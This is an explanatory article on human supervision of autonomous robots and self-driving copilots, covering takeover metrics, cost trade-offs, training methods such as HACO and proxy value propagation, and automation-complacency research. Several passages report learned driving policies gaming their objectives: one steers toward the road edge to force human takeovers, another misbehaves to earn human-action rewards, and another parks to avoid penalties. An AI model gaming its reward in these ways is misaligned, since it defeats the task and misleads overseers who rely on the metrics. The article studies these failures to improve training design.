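The researchers also used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a search with three robots each. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, the teams finished much sooner than predicted because people left robots in different areas and waited for targets to appear nearby, whereas the model assumed that each robot had a separate job. The model still ranked the different teams in almost the right order, and designers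 often need only that ranking.

More human attention doesn't always improve a robot's performance. In an earlier report on this work, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003) found that each robot performed best at a certain level of attention demand, and that further human involvement reduced its performance. Reducing attention demand towards that level lowers the operator's workload and improves performance, but reducing it further frees the operator's time while making the robot perform worse.

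### Robots that wait and operators who lose track

The basic fan-out formula assumes that robots need help one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. In practice, two may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that one is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, $WT$:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

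If a robot can work unattended for 9 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 1 minute of interaction, one operator can handle 10 such robots. If each robot also waits 2 minutes for the operator's attention, this number, called the fan-out, falls to 4.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft on missions against air defences. The aircraft flew themselves, but the person had to change the aircraft's plans when targets or threats changed. The four versions of the software ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

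Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds when the person was busy with another aircraft, and 264 seconds when the person hadn't noticed the problem. The researchers inferred that the person hadn't noticed when an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing. Including waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for the most automated version, so automation helped but didn't stop people from losing track of aircraft.

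Another version warned people about upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. In the busier missions, its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the experiment shows how a feature meant to save attention can distract users instead.

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formulas with actual results. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to remove objects from a maze in eight minutes. Any robot still inside at the end was lost. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something in a video. The times below are averages in seconds, and the last two columns apply the two formulas to them.

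| Robots in team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Fan-out without waits | Fan-out with waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The best teams actually had four to six robots. Beyond six, the number of objects collected stopped rising, and the larger teams lost more robots. The formula without waits gave a reasonable answer only when the researchers had already tried a large team. The formula with waits was more consistent, but its estimates were always too low.

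One likely reason is that the formula counts some time twice. While one robot waits in a queue, the operator is helping another, and the formula has already counted that time as interaction. When a robot waits because the operator hasn't noticed its problem, the operator may not be helping any robot, so that time may not have been counted already. A formula that added only this second kind of wait might do better, but the experiment didn't separate the two.

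### How the share can rise without a better machine

The robots in Crandall and Cummings' experiment were the same in every team, yet their neglect time more than doubled as the teams grew. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, a longer account of the experiment, gives two reasons. People with two robots tended to micromanage them, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with larger teams left the robots alone more, and also sent them deeper into the maze, so each trip took longer.

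If every interaction counted as a takeover and everything else as autonomous, the autonomous share would be 63% for the teams of two and 88% for the teams of eight. But each robot in a team of eight spent half its time waiting for instructions, and the operators were worse at choosing which robot to help next. Part of the rise reflects a real reduction in operator effort, because the operators had been interfering too much with the small teams, but much of it comes from robots standing idle.

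Olsen and Goodrich warned that slowing a robot down has a similar effect. If a robot travels 540 metres between instructions at 1 metre per second, its neglect time is 9 minutes. At half the speed, it is 18 minutes. If each instruction takes a minute, the fan-out rises from 10 to 19. But the operator still gives one instruction a minute, and each instruction still moves a robot 540 metres, so the team covers no more ground with the nine extra robots the company has bought.

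Results can be even worse in practice. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of their bounce robots. Multiplying speed by fan-out gives the distance the team covered per unit of time.

| Speed | Mean fan-out | Speed × fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

At the lowest speed, people kept nearly three times as many robots moving as at the highest, but the robots together covered about half the distance. The slower robots travelled less far on each command, and people took longer between commands, perhaps because they had more robots to keep track of. Slowing down can still make sense if the job is to examine rocks along the way, or if a slower machine does less damage in a collision. Those benefits have to be measured separately, because the share would rise with or without them.

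More autonomy can also move human work to a time the log doesn't cover. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then reason alone for a long time. Its neglect time would be high, but writing the instructions might take so long that the person has less free time than before. They make the same point about engineers who keep reprogramming a robot so that it can run by itself.

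Neglect time offers some protection against counting a failing robot as autonomous, because it ends when performance falls below an acceptable level. A simple takeover log has no such limit, so a robot stuck behind a door all night can have a perfect autonomous share if nobody takes over.

### The cost of takeovers and failures

Attention is only one of the things at stake. If each takeover costs $c$ on average, and each failure that nobody prevents does harm worth $H$, then the total cost of $K$ takeovers and $U$ unhandled failures is:

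$$C = cK + HU$$

The invented numbers below show how reducing the cost of takeovers can raise the cost of failures. A company runs delivery robots for 1,000 hours. A robot requests a takeover when its estimated chance of failure passes a threshold, which the company can set to cautious, middle or bold. Each takeover lasts three minutes and costs $5 in wages and delay, while each unhandled failure costs $1,000.

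| Setting | Takeovers | Autonomous share | Unhandled failures | Cost of takeovers | Cost of failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 600 | 97% | 1 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Middle | 200 | 99% | 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Bold | 40 | 99.8% | 6 | $200 | $6,000 | $6,200 |

The bold setting has the highest autonomous share and the highest cost. Changing from the middle setting to the bold one saves $800 in takeovers but causes four more failures, so it lowers the total cost only if each failure costs less than $200. Changing from the cautious setting to the middle one saves $2,000 in takeovers but causes one more failure, so it lowers the total cost only if a failure costs less than $2,000. If a failure could injure someone, the cautious setting would probably be cheapest.

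If engineers instead improve the robots so that they need only 40 takeovers and still have two unhandled failures, the autonomous share is again 99.8%, but the total cost is $2,200. A company therefore can't tell from the share alone whether its robots have improved or have just been set to take more risks.

The answer also depends on whose costs the company counts. If pedestrians bear $900 of the harm from each failure and the company pays only $100, the bold setting costs the company $800, compared with $1,200 for the middle one. The company would then have a reason to prefer the setting with the highest total cost to everyone.

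Real costs are more complicated. A takeover in the middle of other work may cost more than one the operator expects, and a robot waiting for help may block a road. If a supervisor rides along with each machine, their wages are the same however often they intervene, so at $30 an hour, 1,000 hours of supervision costs $30,000 under any of the three settings. Most of the savings come when one person can look after several machines, which is why staffing matters so much to robotaxi companies.

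### Three ways to set the objective

A designer can balance human effort against risk by minimising the weighted sum $cK + HU$, an approach related to Li and colleagues' training penalty for takeovers. A second option is to cap human effort and make failures as rare as possible within that cap. A third is to set a limit on risk and maximise the autonomous share within it.

In the invented delivery-robot example, the weighted sum favours the middle setting. Capping human time at 2% also favours it, because the cap rules out the cautious setting and the middle one has fewer failures than the bold one. A limit of one unhandled failure per 1,000 hours favours the cautious setting, while a limit of six would allow the bold one despite its high cost.

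Researchers have studied the same choice in classification, where a program labels cases, for example by deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. A program with a "reject option" can leave a difficult case to a doctor. Its coverage is the fraction of cases it decides, which corresponds to the autonomous share. Its selective risk is the average loss on those cases alone.

The weighted version goes back to Chow (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes its best program as one that declines a case when the expected loss from deciding is greater than the cost of declining. If the person always succeeds, the delivery robots would ask for help whenever the chance of failure is above 0.5%, since a takeover costs $5 and a failure costs $1,000.

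The two costs can be hard to put in the same units, especially when one is an operator's time and the other is an injury. The risk-limited version avoids this problem. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the example of a program that must keep its error rate below 2% while deciding as many cases as possible. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for neural networks in which the user chooses the acceptable risk and the program declines enough cases to stay within it with high probability.

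Franc and colleagues proved that, under all three objectives, the program should decide cases whose expected loss is below a threshold and decline those above it. For cases exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random. The threshold differs between objectives, and it can be surprisingly high under a limit on average risk.

Suppose a robot faces 1,000 road crossings. Its chance of failure is 0.1% at 500 of them, 1% at 300 and 5% at 200, and its average failure rate on the crossings it makes alone must not exceed 1%. If it makes only the easier 800 alone, it can expect 3.5 failures, a rate of 0.44%. It can add 112 of the most dangerous crossings and still meet the limit, even though the risk at each is five times that limit, which brings its coverage to 91%.

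Now suppose the company adds another 1,000 easy crossings to the route. The robot can then make every crossing alone with an average failure rate of 0.73%, which is within the company's limit. Coverage has risen to 100%, but the robot is no better, and it now makes all 200 dangerous crossings without help. A separate limit for each type of crossing would prevent this.

A limit of zero failures may be impractical. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied programs that must guarantee they make no mistakes, and found that for some common types of classifier, such a program sometimes has to decline every case, which leaves it with no autonomy.

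The comparison with classification also leaves out much of what makes copilots difficult. A car keeps moving while its driver works out what is wrong, whereas a scan stays the same until a doctor reads it. If the car hands over control a second before a crash, the driver may have no chance to prevent it, and a risk measure that counts only autonomous driving will leave the crash out. The risk limit therefore has to cover the machine and the person together, including what happens just after a handover.

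The choice of objective also determines who benefits when the machine improves. If designers cap human effort, operators work as much as before and the system becomes safer. If designers cap risk, operators take over less often and the risk stays the same, unless the machine already handles everything alone. If designers use a weighted sum of effort and risk, both can change.

A risk limit is only useful if someone can check it. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300,000 hours without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once per 100,000 hours. Takeovers are far more common, so the team can see within days whether a change has reduced them. This makes the autonomous share a convenient target, but the team can see the savings from fewer takeovers long before it has enough evidence about serious failures.

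## Experiments that train machines to need fewer takeovers

Takeovers can guide the people who manage a machine, and they happen often enough to also guide its training, which needs frequent feedback. Li and colleagues used this idea in their 2022 driving experiment. Their training method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), makes a higher level of automation an explicit goal.

HACO was meant to avoid the weaknesses of two older approaches. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. A programmer has to write a formula for that reward, which is hard when good driving includes overtaking, yielding and stopping in an emergency. The program also crashes a lot while it learns. In imitation learning, the program copies recordings of human driving. This avoids crashes during training, but good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain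 few examples of recovering from it. Once the program makes a small mistake, it is in a situation that wasn't in its training data.

### The three terms of HACO

HACO trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise the sum of three terms, averaged over the situations $s$ and actions $a$ that come up in training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{int}(s,a)\right]$$

The first term, $Q$, is a neural network's estimate of how well an action fits what the person wants. The network learns from takeovers, without being given a score. During a takeover, the system records the person's action and the action the program would have taken, and training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the program's. A further step spreads these values backwards in time, so that an action leading to a highly valued situation gets some of that value. Changing lanes early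 to avoid a traffic cone can therefore gain value even if nobody took over at that moment.

The second term, $\mathcal{H}$, is entropy, which measures how varied the program's choices are. It encourages the program to keep trying different actions within the range the person allows.

The third term subtracts the expected cost of future takeovers. The cost of a single takeover depends on the angle between the program's action $a_n$ and the person's action $a_h$, with each action treated as an arrow:

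$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so the cost runs from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose an action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, each between −1 and 1. The program outputs (0, 1), straight ahead at full throttle. The person takes over with (0.6, −0.8), a right turn with hard braking. Both arrows have length 1, so the cosine is 0 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8 and the cost is 1.8. If the program had been braking in a straight line, (0, −1), the cost would have been 0.2.

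The cosine does not depend on the size of an action. If the program brakes gently when the person brakes hard, the penalty is zero, although the difference could decide whether the car stops in time. The penalty reaches its maximum of 2 even when the person brakes very slightly and the program accelerates very slightly.

Only the first step of a takeover has a cost, because the action at that step is the one that prompted the person to step in. HACO then adds up future costs with a second value function:

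$$Q^{int}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{int}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a penalty counts 1% less for each step it lies in the future. At ten steps per second, a takeover penalty of 1.8 counts as about 1.1 five seconds beforehand and 0.66 ten seconds beforehand. This discourages the program from entering a junction too fast, even if the person doesn't step in until the car is halfway across.

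### How well the trained car drove

One person supervised each training run, which lasted about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The person was in control for an average of 8,316 steps, or 28%, and this share fell as training went on. Li and colleagues then tested the program without a human on 50 road scenes not used in training. It reached its destination in 83% of the test drives.

The closest reinforcement-learning program reached its destination in 82% of drives, but it needed a million training steps. It also had about 2,770 safety violations during training, which in this simulator are collisions with vehicles or obstacles. HACO had about 30, mostly because its training was much shorter. Per 1,000 steps, the other program had 2.8 violations and HACO had 1.0, so human protection cut the rate by a little under two-thirds. The total still matters when training a real car, because each violation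 would be a real collision.

Without a human, the finished program averaged 0.79 violations per test drive, about the same as the reinforcement-learning program and five times as many as a human driver. It also drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions. When people took over, they usually slowed the car down, so the program learned to favor slowing down.

A smaller test in another simulator, CARLA, supports the finding that HACO learns quickly. After ten minutes and 8,000 steps of training, HACO completed 35% of its test drives in an unfamiliar town, the same share as a reinforcement-learning program completed after 500,000 steps.

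All this evidence comes from very few people. The researchers repeated the main experiment three times and ran most of the variations once, so a different supervisor might have produced quite different results.

### Forced rescues and parked cars

The researchers also removed or changed parts of HACO to see what each part did. Without the takeover cost, the program drove straight for the edge of the road and failed every test drive. During training, a person had always taken over near the edge and steered back to situations with high values, so the program had learned to make the person drive. Its $Q$ function described how well the person and program did together, which gave the program no reason to prefer driving by itself.

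In another variation, every takeover cost 1, however much the person's action differed from the program's. This program never left its starting place. People often react late, so the program may already be correcting its mistake when they take over. A constant cost penalizes the correction as heavily as the mistake, so the program couldn't learn which of its actions were wrong. The cosine cost reduces this problem because it is almost zero when the program is already doing what the person wants.

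The parked car had 0.42 safety violations per test drive, about half as many as the complete version of HACO, and would have given a supervisor no dangerous driving to correct. It looks better on both measures than a car that reaches its destination 83% of the time. An objective that reduces takeovers therefore also has to include progress on the task.

Finally, the researchers asked people to step in less often but drive for longer each time. Success in the tests fell to 40%. Each takeover gives the program one clear example of an action the person rejected, so the program had fewer of these examples. A supervisor who steps in often during training may therefore produce a machine that needs less help later.

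### Costs to other drivers

A car can avoid takeovers and still disturb the traffic around it. If it brakes suddenly for an obstacle, the cars behind have to brake too, and the disturbance can spread down the line even though the person in the first car may be satisfied. In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the HACO approach to penalise actions that disturbed the traffic behind the car as well as actions that led to takeovers. They simulated a self-driving car at the head of a line of human-driven cars.

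They compare the arrangement to a driving school, where the instructor grabs the wheel in an emergency but also teaches the student to consider other road users. The traffic penalty applies even if the supervisor doesn't notice a problem, but it relies on the simulator's model of how people follow the car in front. A program could therefore learn to accommodate simulated drivers who react differently from real ones.

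### Training without an explicit takeover cost

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) dropped the separate takeover cost. Its method gives the person's action during a takeover a value of +1 and the program's rejected action a value of −1, then spreads these values to earlier situations, as HACO does. The −1 acts as a penalty, and the fixed limits keep values from growing so large that the program learns extreme actions.

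They had first considered a simpler scheme, with a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for rejected ones. But the car never carries out a rejected action, so the training data can't show what would have happened next, which this kind of learning requires. That left only the +1 reward for human actions, and the program learned to behave badly so that people would take over, as in the HACO test without a takeover cost.

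Proxy value propagation also draws half of each training batch from human driving and half from the program's own driving. Without this split, the program's examples would far outnumber the human ones as takeovers became rarer. One program repeatedly lost the ability to pull away from a standstill, even after its supervisor had demonstrated it several times, because each demonstration was so short.

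Real people supervised the experiments, using three kinds of control. In each case, training lasted 40,000 steps.

| Control | HACO: takeover share | HACO: test success | Proxy value propagation: takeover share | Proxy value propagation: test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 53% | 36% | 26% | 81% |
| Gamepad | 71% | 0% | 19% | 92% |
| Keyboard | 48% | 14% | 37% | 86% |

The new method was better with every control, but HACO did far worse here than in its original experiment, where its takeover share was 28% and its success rate 83%. People tend to push a gamepad stick as far as it will go, and HACO learned these extreme actions. That can't explain the poor result with a steering wheel, which the 2022 experiment also used. The rerun also learned from 128 examples at a time instead of the original 1,024, and its learning rate was three times as high. The table probably exaggerates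 how much of the improvement came from the new method.

Peng and colleagues asked their five participants, all students with driving licences, how stressful each method was to train. On a scale where 5 is the most relaxed, proxy value propagation scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3. Intervention weighted regression, which copies human driving and gives extra weight to corrections, scored 4.5, even though people using the keyboard had to drive for 79% of its training steps, compared with 48% for HACO. Participants disliked jerky, unpredictable driving, and a program that drives smoothly but needs more correction may be easier to supervise than one that needs less but could swerve at any moment.

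### Robots that ask for help

All these methods need a person to watch the whole time. An older line of research tried to reduce that work by letting the program decide when it needed a person. It began with DAgger (2011), in which an expert labels the correct action for each situation the program gets into. This teaches the program to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert has to keep supplying labels. SafeDAgger (2017) added a classifier that predicts when the program's action is unsafe, so that the program can call on the expert only then. HG-DAgger (2019) went back to having the human decide when to take over.

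LazyDAgger (2021) used two thresholds to try to reduce the number of switches between person and robot, because each switch interrupts the person. For example, a robot might hand over control when its predicted error exceeds 0.5 and take it back only when the error falls below 0.1. With a single threshold, a robot whose error hovered around 0.5 would keep handing control back and forth. Using two thresholds makes takeovers rarer but longer, so the takeover share could rise even as interruptions fall.

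ThriftyDAgger, from the same year, lets the designer choose roughly how often the robot may ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high risk of failing. If the designer chooses 10%, the program sets its thresholds so that about a tenth of recent situations exceed them. The robot might then ask at about the same rate after a month of training as on the first day, although it now asks about harder situations. Its request rate is therefore a poor measure of how good the policy is.

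With several robots, someone also has to decide which one gets help first. Fleet-DAgger (2022) addressed this problem with a measure called return on human effort, which is roughly the robots' total reward divided by the human effort used. Suppose a group of delivery robots makes 200 deliveries with 20 hours of human help, or 10 deliveries per hour of help. With a different rule for assigning people, it makes 150 deliveries with 10 hours of help, or 15 per hour. The second rule has the higher return even though the robots make 50 fewer deliveries.

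Unlike the autonomous share, the return is zero for robots that stand still. But it accounts for accidents only if the designer includes them in the reward.

### Real people and simulated supervisors

Cai and colleagues kept the human supervisor but made supervising easier. Their method, predictive preference learning, forecasts where the car will go if it repeats its current action for ten steps and draws the path on the screen as a line of dots. If the dots reach another car, the person can take over before the danger is close.

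The forecast also lets the program learn more from each correction. If someone steers right to avoid a cone, the program assumes that the person would also prefer steering right to the program's own action in the next few forecast situations. Forecasting further ahead covers more of the dangerous situations, but the correction fits them less well, since steering right is no longer useful once the car has passed the cone. Forecasting four steps ahead worked best in the driving task.

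The researchers compared their method with HACO, proxy value propagation, Ensemble-DAgger and others, first with people as supervisors and then with a neural network. Ensemble-DAgger triggers a request for help when several copies of a program disagree, and expert intervention learning treats the moments before a takeover as mistakes.

| Method | Real people: takeover share | Real people: test success | Simulated supervisor: takeover share | Simulated supervisor: test success |
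|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive preference learning | 29% | 76% | 20% | 80% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% | 29% | 49% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 38% | 36% | 32% | 41% |
| Proxy value propagation | 49% | 46% | 25% | 56% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 52% | 23% | 27% | 33% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| Expert intervention learning | 69% | 1% | 39% | 11% |

Methods trained for 10,000 steps, except predictive preference learning, which trained for only 6,000 with the simulated supervisor. Predictive preference learning had the lowest takeover share and the highest success with both kinds of supervisor, which is good evidence that it learns faster. The short training also helps explain the low scores of HACO and proxy value propagation, which trained three or four times as long in their own experiments.

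For the methods in which people choose when to step in, takeover shares were much higher with real supervisors than with simulated ones. HACO's share was 63% compared with 26%, and proxy value propagation's was 49% compared with 25%. The simulated supervisor applies the same fixed rule at every step, so a share measured with one poorly predicts how much work a person would have.

Predictive preference learning did even better in a simulated table-wiping task, where the supervisor controlled a robot arm for about 10% of the training steps, compared with 58% for proxy value propagation. But all the results for robot arms came from simulated supervisors, so they show that the method needs fewer corrections from a consistent expert but don't show how often a person watching the same arm would step in.

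### Four rounds of correction on physical robots

The strongest evidence from physical robots comes from *I3L*, published in October 2026, which covers two simulated tasks and six real ones. In the real tasks, a robot arm hung mugs and inserted pegs, while a larger two-armed robot on wheels made breakfast bowls, packed books, put popcorn in a microwave and turned on a radio.

Each robot first learned from 75 or 100 complete human demonstrations. An operator then supervised it for 25 attempts at the task and took over when it was about to fail. The researchers added the corrections to the training data and retrained the policy from its original starting point. They did four rounds of this supervision and retraining.

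Between the first and fourth rounds, the time under human control per attempt fell by 72%, averaged over the eight tasks. The number of takeovers fell by 63%, so most of the reduction came from fewer takeovers, though the remaining ones were also shorter. When the robots then worked alone, their average success rate was 94%, up from 26% before the corrections. Robots that received 100 additional full demonstrations instead of corrections reached 58%. Corrections helped more because they were concentrated on the steps the robot got wrong.

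Updating the policy between rounds also helped. For comparison, the researchers collected all 100 corrected attempts at each of the two simulated tasks in one batch, using the original policy throughout. Success at putting strawberries in a bowl was 89% with one batch and 93% with four rounds. For opening a fridge and picking up a radio, it was 80% with one batch and 90% with four rounds. A policy that no longer makes its first mistakes gets further into the task and makes new ones, which the operator can then correct.

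The average hides steps where the robot kept needing help. When it packed books, operators soon had little to do while it picked them up, but in the fourth round they were still taking over when it had to lift a basket with both hands. A household that bought this robot could leave it alone for most of the job but would regularly have to help with the lift.

Operators also still had to watch all 25 attempts in the fourth round, which takes about 35 minutes at the household tasks' average of 83 seconds per attempt.

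### Learning from late and needless takeovers

Unlike laboratory operators, who know they are teaching a robot, drivers on public roads mostly want to reach their destination. They may take over too late to set a good example, or when nothing is wrong. In *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues studied how to learn from such takeovers. Their data came from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers and safety testers supervised a system that steered the car. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 takeovers, each with 30 seconds of driving before and after it.

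About 36% of the original takeovers involved navigation, such as a missed right turn, a third involved lane changes, and only 22% involved avoiding obstacles. Fewer takeovers on these roads could therefore mean that the cars had become better at following directions but still put people in danger about as often.

The simplest way to use the recordings is to train the system to copy them. But a recording that begins a few seconds before a takeover contains the system's mistake followed by the driver's hurried correction, so the system would learn to make the mistake and then swerve. If the takeover was needless, the system would learn to abandon a good plan.

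The researchers instead shifted the driver's correction earlier, in steps of half a second. Some of the shifted paths ran off the road because the turn now came a few metres too soon. They therefore added variations on the system's own plans and trained a second network to score all the options. The best option replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored clearly higher.

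The tests used computer reconstructions of real road scenes. The original system succeeded in 70.9% of them. Copying the recordings raised this to 75.3%, and the new method to 81.6%. More than half of the total improvement therefore depended on treating the takeovers as imperfect evidence. Because the scenes were reconstructed, the tests don't show how much less often humans would have to take over on real roads.

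### Do fewer takeovers mean a better policy?

Among the methods that Cai and colleagues compared, those with lower takeover shares usually had higher test success. With real supervisors, the rank correlation between takeover share and test success across the seven methods was −0.89, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. With the simulated supervisor, it was −0.71. In both cases, the method with the lowest takeover share had the highest test success.

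The relationship does not hold when the differences in takeover share are small. In a simulated task where a robot arm placed a metal ring on a peg, predictive preference learning and expert intervention learning each needed human control for 48,000 of 200,000 steps. Predictive preference learning then succeeded in 51% of tests, and expert intervention learning in 25%. In the driving task, four variations on predictive preference learning needed between 1,800 and 2,000 steps of help, and their success ranged from 36% to 81%. The total help during training measures how much teaching a program received, and one program can learn much more than another from the same amount.

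Choosing the program with fewer takeovers sometimes means choosing the worse one. Peng and colleagues tested a version of their method in CARLA that did not balance human and machine examples. It used 2,800 steps of human driving and completed 33% of its test drives, while the full method used 6,600 steps and completed 73%. The comparison rests on only a few training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

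Many of these methods also treat the absence of a takeover as approval, but results in *I3L* cast doubt on this. *I3L* compared robots trained on everything recorded, including the stretches where the robot worked without correction, with robots trained only on demonstrations and corrections. Training on everything did almost as well in the fridge task, with 88% success instead of 90%, but much worse in the strawberry task, with 11% instead of 93%. The operator had let a lot of poor work pass, perhaps because it had not yet gone wrong badly enough to correct.

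Testing the robots without a supervisor is the best check, and it makes the *I3L* result convincing. If takeovers had fallen because operators had become more tolerant or quicker with the controls, the robots would not have succeeded so much more often by themselves. Such a test is easy in a simulator and reasonably safe in a popcorn task. It would be dangerous with a car in traffic, which is why the car has a supervisor.

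A formula from Peng and colleagues shows what can go wrong when the supervisor has to stay. Let $\psi$ be the takeover share, $\varepsilon$ the chance that the person makes a mistake at a step while in control, and $\kappa$ the chance that the program makes a mistake at a step and the person fails to step in. The chance of a mistake at any step is then at most:

$$\kappa + \varepsilon\psi$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\kappa$ is 0.5%. If training reduces the takeover share from 30% to 10%, the limit falls from 0.8% to 0.6%. But if the person also pays less attention because the machine rarely needs help, and $\kappa$ doubles to 1%, the limit rises to 1.1%.

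The training experiments could not show whether that happens. The researchers assumed that people would stay attentive throughout, and arranged the work to make this likely. Sessions lasted no more than an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours between them.

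## Laboratory studies of people supervising automation

Engineers who train a copilot can make sure its supervisors are rested and alert, but once the system is in use, people may have to watch it for months while hardly ever having to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how this affects them, considers industrial plants where automatic controllers ran the process and an operator took over in abnormal conditions.

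Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. The operator therefore has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant normally, but now has less practice at controlling it. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy control.

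Operators also need an up-to-date understanding of the process, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. It roughly means knowing what is going on well enough to decide what to do. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act without that understanding.

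Monitoring is a poor way to maintain this awareness. People can't stay alert for rare events for long, so a plant needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

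One of Bainbridge's remedies was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Fifteen minutes in an eight-hour shift would lower the autonomous share by about three percentage points, so a company that cared only about that share would drop the practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

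### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Bainbridge argued from examples and individual studies, which can't show how general the problem is. Later researchers called the pattern the lumberjack effect. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. On this view, more automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse when it fails. Three of the four researchers had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies.

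The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked manual work 0 and the automated systems 1, 2 and so on by degree of automation. They then ranked the same systems by how well people performed with them. Systems that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

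$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_x)(P - T_y)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $D$ is the number in opposite orders, and $P$ is the number of all pairs. $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. Tau runs from −1 to 1. With four systems there are six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, tau is 4/6, or 0.67. If an experiment has three systems and only the most automated one differs from the others, tau is 2 divided by the square root of 6, or 0.82.

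The researchers averaged tau over the experiments that measured each outcome.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

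More automation was associated with better routine performance, worse recovery from failures and poorer awareness. Workload also fell, but the fall narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted. Testing for effects in either direction would double the p-values, and only the improvement in routine performance would still be significant.

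Tau also measures the consistency of a pattern, not its size. If the differences are significant, tau is −1 whether each step up in automation adds a second or a minute to the time people need to recover.

The workload result is an average of very different findings. Six experiments found less workload with more automation, four found no relationship and two found a strong increase. One of those two, the 1999 experiment with thirty people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had a tau of 0.80 for workload. Its participants' situation awareness also improved with more automation.

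The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing systems that only gathered and analysed information with systems that also recommended or chose an action. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. The researchers suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended that people keep some part in those choices wherever recovery from failures is a serious concern.

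The −0.90 figure should be treated with caution because it seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. The boundary also does not help to compare copilots, because a car that steers until its driver steps in has already crossed it, whether the autonomous share is 90% or 99%.

### Students and control-room crews

Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that these four give little support to the trade-off. Airline pilots performed routine tasks better with more automation, but air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure. In two studies, military personnel supervised uncrewed aircraft, and more automation had no effect on their routine performance in one and worsened it in the other. None of the three studies that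 measured situation awareness found a loss.

However, these studies were small. One of the military studies had six participants, and the other had three for each version of the system. The meta-analysis treated every non-significant difference as a tie, so a study with too few participants to detect an effect was likely to get a tau of zero.

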